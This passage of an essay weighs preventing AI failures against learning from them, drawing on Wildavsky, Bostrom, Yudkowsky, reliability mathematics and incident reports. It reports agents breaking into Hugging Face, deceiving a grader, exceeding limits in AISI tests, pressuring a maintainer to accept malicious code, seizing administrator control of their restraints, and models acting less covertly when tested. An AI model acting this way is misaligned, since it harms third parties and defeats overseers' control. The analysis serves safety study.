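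Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill in September to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the National Transportation Safety Board. The board could compel witnesses to appear, and would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It might have had no authority to investigate the attack on Hugging Face that prompted many of these proposals, because Hugging Face is a private company. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, Markey will have to reintroduce it and could then widen its scope.

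## How to divide effort between preventing failures and learning from them

Even if companies opened all their records, they and their investigators would have limited money and few skilled people. The more time engineers spend reconstructing past failures, the less they have to look for future ones. The best way to divide that time depends on which failures people can foresee and which they can survive.

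### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. It includes post-incident analysis and the spare money, skills and variety of methods that let people recover from a surprise.

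In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people could predict what would happen and also knew what to do about it. If either condition was missing, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a precaution against the wrong danger can do harm and use up money that would have made people safer in other ways. The mix-up between the two Dr Shahs at the dental practice meets both conditions, since it is easy to foresee and a clearer name in the calendar prevents it. The practice can't predict what mistakes next year's version of the agent will make, and doesn't know how to prevent them.

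Wildavsky's argument has three premises. Nobody can be certain what a new technology will do. Safety and harm usually come from the same things, so people who ban a risky drug also lose its benefits. And a whole system stays safe only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail, because otherwise it can't adapt to new dangers. He concluded that a society that forbids risky trials never gains the knowledge that would have made it safer.

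In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky (1979) argued that a rule forbidding any trial without a guarantee of success would have stopped the steam engine. He thought the possible harms were endless compared with those that actually occur, so he would have guarded against only the most likely or most dangerous and dealt with the rest as they arose. He conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond.

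Short thought Wildavsky's book went too far. Wildavsky had reasoned that because society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many of these hazards had existed before scientists discovered them through careful monitoring, some of which existed because governments had tried to anticipate harm. He also objected that the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who gain from the trial, and that companies' short-term interests don't reliably lead to the kind of trial and error that improves safety.

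### Errors that nobody can learn from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) against relying on trial and error for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its future. Nobody would be able to learn from such an error, so people have to rely on foresight. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that engineers usually get difficult things right after several failures, but that the first serious attempt to control an AI system capable of killing everyone has to work.

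This argument depends on two premises: that some AI failures would be irreversible, and that experience with weaker systems won't reliably show how to control the first dangerous one. The second matters more for dividing effort, because if weaker systems fail in the same ways first, and people survive those failures, investigators can learn from them in time.

The best reply to Bostrom and Yudkowsky is therefore that milder failures would probably come before a catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past their restrictions and tried to deceive a grader, and people could study both behaviours afterwards. Foresight without such experience can also go badly wrong, as it did when Boeing's engineers carefully tested their fuselage for the wrong kind of crack.

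Yudkowsky answers that a weak system may behave well only because it couldn't succeed by behaving badly. A more capable system could, so a correction that worked on the weak one might fail when it was most needed. Nobody can test this directly before such a system exists, but the experiments on scheming give some reason to take it seriously, since models that recognised a test were less likely to act covertly.

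Wildavsky's argument has a corresponding weakness, because his evidence that society learns from its mistakes comes only from mistakes it survived. If one technology in a thousand caused an unrecoverable disaster, the record of the first few hundred would probably look just as reassuring.

Wildavsky had partly accepted this point ten years before his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, he and Weiner (1978) wrote that people in a society so insecure that the slightest error seemed able to spread and cause catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. So Wildavsky and Bostrom could agree to prevent irreversible failures and learn from the others. They would still disagree about which AI failures are irreversible, and people may not know where the threshold is until they have crossed it. Short raised the same worry about environmental damage.

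### Common causes and rare ones

Learning also has limits when every failure is survivable. Suppose an AI system has ten common causes of failure, each of which produces one failure a year on average, and a thousand rare causes, each of which produces one failure in a thousand years. If nobody learns anything, the expected number of failures over ten years is

10 × 10 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 110

Now suppose that engineers investigate every failure and permanently remove its cause. Each cause can then produce at most one failure. If failures occur at random, a cause that would produce λ failures a year gets through t years without producing any with probability e^(−λt). The expected number of failures over ten years is

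10 × (1 − e^(−10)) + 1,000 × (1 − e^(−0.01)) = 10.00 + 9.95 = 19.95

Investigation prevents 82% of all failures, but almost none of those from rare causes. It can only prevent repeats, and nearly every failure from a rare cause is the first from that cause. The table also shows the effect of engineers halving the rate of every cause in advance.

| Expected failures over ten years | From common causes | From rare causes | Total |
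|---|---|---|---|
| **No prevention or learning** | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| **Each cause removed after its first failure** | 10 | 9.95 | 19.95 |
| **Every rate halved in advance** | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| **Both** | 9.93 | 4.99 | 14.92 |

If the company can do only prevention or only investigation, investigation avoids far more failures. If it already investigates every failure, adding prevention avoids about five more, nearly all of them from rare causes. Halving the rate of common causes then helps very little, because each will probably still cause one failure before engineers remove it.

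The total number of failures can be misleading if rare failures are worse. If a common failure costs £1,000 and a rare one £1 million, the expected loss without prevention or learning is £10.1 million. Investigation prevents 82% of the failures but reduces the expected loss by only 1.4%, to £9.96 million.

An inquiry can do much better if it uncovers a weakness that many rare causes share. Suppose the thousand causes belong to five classes of 200, and an inquiry into any one failure lets engineers remove its whole class. Each class would otherwise produce a failure every five years, so the expected number of rare failures over ten years is

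5 × (1 − e^(−2)) = 4.3

That is less than half the 9.95 expected when engineers remove one cause at a time. After *Columbia*, NASA's engineers removed one cause but left others of the same kind in place. OpenAI's engineers did the same when they blocked only the known routes to the internet.

### How long learning takes

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out a general version of this calculation for software. After t years of use, a fault that would cause λ failures a year has survived with probability e^(−λt), so on average it still contributes

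λ × e^(−λt)

failures a year. This is small if λ is large, because engineers have almost certainly found the fault, and small if λ is tiny, because the fault seldom causes trouble. It is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. After ten years, the worst faults to have left are therefore those that cause a failure about once a decade. A program that started with N faults will have an expected failure rate of no more than

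N / (et)

For the 1,010 causes in the example, this limit after ten years is 37 failures a year. The expected rate is only 0.99, because none of the causes fails about once a decade. The limit is useful when engineers can estimate how many faults there are but not how often each will cause a failure. Learning can be slow in the worst case, since reducing the limit tenfold takes ten times as much use.

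The limit assumes that engineers correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure, that a correction doesn't make other faults more active, and that people keep using the software in the same way. If engineers need five failures to identify each fault, the limit is five times higher. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with records from several systems, and in the long run the failure rates mostly stayed below it. One exception was a telephone switching system, whose reliability appeared to drop when engineers installed it at new sites, perhaps because the new users activated different faults.

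In their calculation, a faulty correction matters little if the software stays in use long enough to expose the new fault. AI companies often replace a model within months. If the new model has different weaknesses, much of what was learned about the old one no longer applies. Lessons about a model's surroundings, such as which passwords an agent should have, remain useful for longer.

### Adams's faults at IBM

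In real software, the rates at which faults cause failures can vary even more than in the example. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published estimates of how often known faults in the company's products would cause failures. About a third would cause one only once in 5,000 years of running on one machine, while about 2% would cause one at least every five years. In a program with 1,000 faults in these proportions, the 20 most active would cause at least four failures a year, while the 333 least active would together cause about one every 15 years.

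Adams studied whether customers should install corrections before a fault affected them. He found that most of the benefit came from correcting a small number of active faults, which people discovered early. Once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer did better to wait for a problem than to install every correction, because installation costs money and a correction can introduce a new fault.

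This supports learning from failures when they are minor. But Adams measured the benefit of a correction by how many problems it prevented. By that measure, a fault that would kill someone once in 5,000 years is hardly worth correcting.

*What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) calls Adams's data set tiny but notes that it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had usage data because it charged customers by machine usage. Without such data, researchers can't distinguish a fault that seldom causes failures from one in a program that hardly anyone runs.

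Looking for faults before release doesn't necessarily show which ones will matter either. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* (1999) describes a study by Fenton and Ohlsson of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no faults in operation. A high count before release probably meant testers had examined the module thoroughly. An AI company that finds many problems in one part of an agent may therefore have made that part safer, and should also look at the parts where it found few.

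Adams's figures are for one machine, but a developer can learn from failures on every customer's machine. If 10,000 customers run a program continuously, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on each machine appears about twice a year across all of them. The same is true of AI agents that run on one model. Suppose a thousand dental practices use the same agent, and each faces the thousand rare causes from the example. Over ten years, they can expect a total of 9,950 rare failures if each practice learns only from its own, but about 1,000 if the developer removes each cause everywhere after it first appears at any practice.

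Sharing lessons can make investigation effective against failures that any one user would rarely see. But investigation can't prevent the first failure from a cause, so it isn't enough if one failure would be catastrophic.

### Near misses and Heinrich's triangle

Near misses can reveal a cause before it does harm. Suppose each of the thousand rare causes produces one near miss every ten years, which is 100 times its rate of harmful failures. If engineers notice every near miss and remove its cause, the expected number of harmful failures over ten years falls from 9.95 to 6.3. If they do this for only one near miss in ten, it falls to 9.5.

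The full effort would take about 630 near-miss investigations, or about 170 for each harmful failure prevented. That would be well worth the time to prevent explosions, but not to prevent missed dental appointments.

The calculation assumes that near misses and disasters have the same causes, which safety specialists have debated for decades. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many managers concluded that reducing the minor events at the bottom would proportionally reduce the disasters at the top.

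Critics object that minor events often have different causes from major accidents. In March 2005, staff at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, causing an explosion that killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. A company can prevent slips and falls without making such an overfill any less likely.

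In the earlier example, removing each cause after its first failure cuts total failures by 82%, but it cuts failures from rare causes by only half of one per cent. A manager who tracked only the total might wrongly think that disasters had become much rarer too.

In later editions of his book, Heinrich limited his ratio to similar accidents, which is easier to defend. The near miss at Davis-Besse, for example, resembled Three Mile Island in the ways that mattered. An investigator choosing between near misses can ask what stopped each one from becoming a disaster, and how easily that could have failed. At the dental practice, an agent that almost sent one patient's medical records to another deserves more attention than fifty misspelt names.

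### The British test runs

In the AI Security Institute's (AISI) hacking tests in July 2026, agents exceeded their limits in 10 of 122 runs, which was a near miss of the more important kind. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tested seven models with open internet access and without the developers' misuse filters to measure the most they could do.

One agent pressured a maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

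Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but AI agents in ordinary use normally have the filters on, so this isn't their failure rate. Results also differed widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, though by the rule of three their true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

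AISI's investigators looked beyond a narrow cause. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. Correcting the instructions would have removed that cause, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the investigators also looked at the design of the tests. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable, and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved.

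It is now restricting what agents can reach on the internet and monitoring tests as they run. It will also design tests on the assumption that a capable agent may go beyond its task. These changes address a class of failures, including methods that no agent has tried yet. They should also help with agents that have goals other than passing a hacking test, though the July runs can't show how often such agents would behave this way.

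### Containment and recovery

The main advantage of containment, which means limiting how far a failure can spread, is that staff can do it without knowing why the failure happened. After its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, the institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Recovery, or repairing the damage, can also begin before anyone knows the cause. The institute worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted.

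Containment overlaps with prevention, because engineers have to build it before a failure. It differs from most prevention because it can work against causes that nobody has thought of. Return to the ten rare failures expected over ten years, each costing £1 million. Suppose containment reduces the cost of a failure to a tenth in 80% of cases and does nothing in the rest. The average cost is then

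0.8 × £0.1 million + 0.2 × £1 million = £0.28 million

and the expected loss falls from £10 million to £2.8 million. To achieve as much by removing causes in advance, engineers would have to find 720 of the thousand.

The calculation depends on the 80% figure being right, and a failure that makes containment necessary can also disable it. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a system meant to restrict them. In September, the mechanism that should have automatically ended OpenAI's training run didn't work. Containment also can't begin until someone notices a problem. The British agents' unauthorised activity started on 25 July, three days before the alert.

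Recovery can also end too early. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026), an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that a system restarting without trouble doesn't show that it is fixed. It recommends reproducing the failure, where that is safe, and then showing that the new controls withstand a similar challenge. These tests take time away from other work, but a team that skips them may have to investigate the same failure twice.

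Containment can also make Wildavsky's trial and error safer. He wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses", and engineers can keep the dose small by limiting what a new system can reach. The company behind the dental agent could release an update to ten practices for a month before giving it to a thousand. If the update cancels every appointment on its first day, the mistake affects ten practices instead of a thousand.

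This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. An AI system might behave well for as long as the limits hold, and recovery planning can't help with a failure that nobody survives. All the useful work on such failures has to happen beforehand, including the study of milder failures in weaker systems.

The manager of the dental practice should spend her free afternoon setting up the approval rule first if the agent could cancel a whole week's appointments at once. The rule would stop a mass cancellation whatever caused it, and last month's logs probably contain no sign of something so rare. If the agent can change only one appointment at a time, she would do better to read the logs, find the mistake that recurs and remove its cause.
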